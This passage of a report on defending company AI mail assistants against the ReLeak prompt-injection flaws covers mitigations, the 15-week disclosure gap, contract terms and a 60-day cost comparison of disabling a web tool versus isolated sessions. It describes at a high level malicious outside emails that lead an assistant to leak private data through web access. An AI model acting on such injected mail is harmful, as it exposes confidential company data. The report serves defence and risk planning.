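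Three other measures can reduce the damage. Varonis advises companies to disconnect every app that the assistant doesn't actively need, and The Next Web suggests restricting which files Copilot indexes. Both measures limit what a thief can get but don't prevent the attack. If the vendor allows it, a company can also stop the assistant from searching mail sent from outside the company. That would have blocked the entry point of all three ReLeak attacks, unless a colleague forwarded the malicious email. Employees would lose the assistant's help with outside mail but could still use it for internal work.

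Customers can use these options only if they know about the flaw. Cato had reported all three ReLeak flaws by 20 August and published them on 3 December. For those 15 weeks, a customer who relied on public information had no reason to switch anything off, so the decision was Microsoft's alone. A buyer should therefore ask for a contract that provides a separate switch for each ability, access to the logs, and a warning when a serious flaw will stay open for longer than an agreed number of days. The buyer should also test each switch on receiving it, since Atlassian's setting for web search left open the route that mattered.

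### Sixty days with the web tool on or off

The company runs its own mail assistant, so it can make the choice itself. Suppose employees make 1,000 requests a day that involve opening web pages, each request takes two minutes longer without the tool, and an employee's time costs $60 an hour. Switching the tool off would then cost $2,000 a day, or $120,000 over 60 days.

In the company's tests, the reported attack works 40% of the time. If a successful attack costs $200,000, as in the earlier calculation, each attack email costs $80,000 on average. Leaving the tool on is cheaper only if fewer than 1.5 such emails arrive in 60 days, or one every 40 days.

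A middle option is to allow web pages only in separate sessions without private data, as in the design for limiting the assistant. Suppose 30% of requests need both mail and the web, so this limit costs $600 a day. The table gives the total cost of each option, leaving out the harm from leaks of the employee's questions, which are still possible in these sessions.

| For 60 days | If one attack email arrives | If ten arrive |
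|---|---|---|
| Leave the tool on | $80,000 | $800,000 |
| Allow it only in separate sessions | $36,000 | $36,000 |
| Switch it off | $120,000 | $120,000 |

Separate sessions are the cheapest option in both cases, but the engineers need a week to build and test them. Switching the tool off for that week and using separate sessions for the other 53 days costs $14,000 plus $31,800, or $45,800 in total. Leaving the tool on during the first week would save about $5,000 on average if only one attack email arrives in the 60 days. The company should still switch the tool off for that week, because the saving is small compared with the risk of losing a confidential contract and depends on a guess about how many attackers know of the flaw.

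If attack emails arrive at a steady rate, the work lost by switching a feature off and the expected damage from leaving it on both grow with each day of the repair. The length of the repair therefore has little effect on which is greater, and a vendor's promise of a quick repair is no reason to leave the feature on. The exception is a repair that takes only a few hours, when switching the feature off and on again may cause more trouble than it prevents. A long repair strengthens the case for switching off because it gives others more time to find or publish the flaw.

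The company should also decide in advance what would change the plan. If details of the flaw become public or the logs show an attempt to exploit it, the company should recheck that the separate sessions have no route to private data, and switch the tool off if anyone has doubts. If the repair isn't ready on day 60, the separate sessions should stay in place. The merger team should go without the tool until testers have tried and failed to get data out of the repaired version, because even the team's questions could reveal which company it plans to buy.
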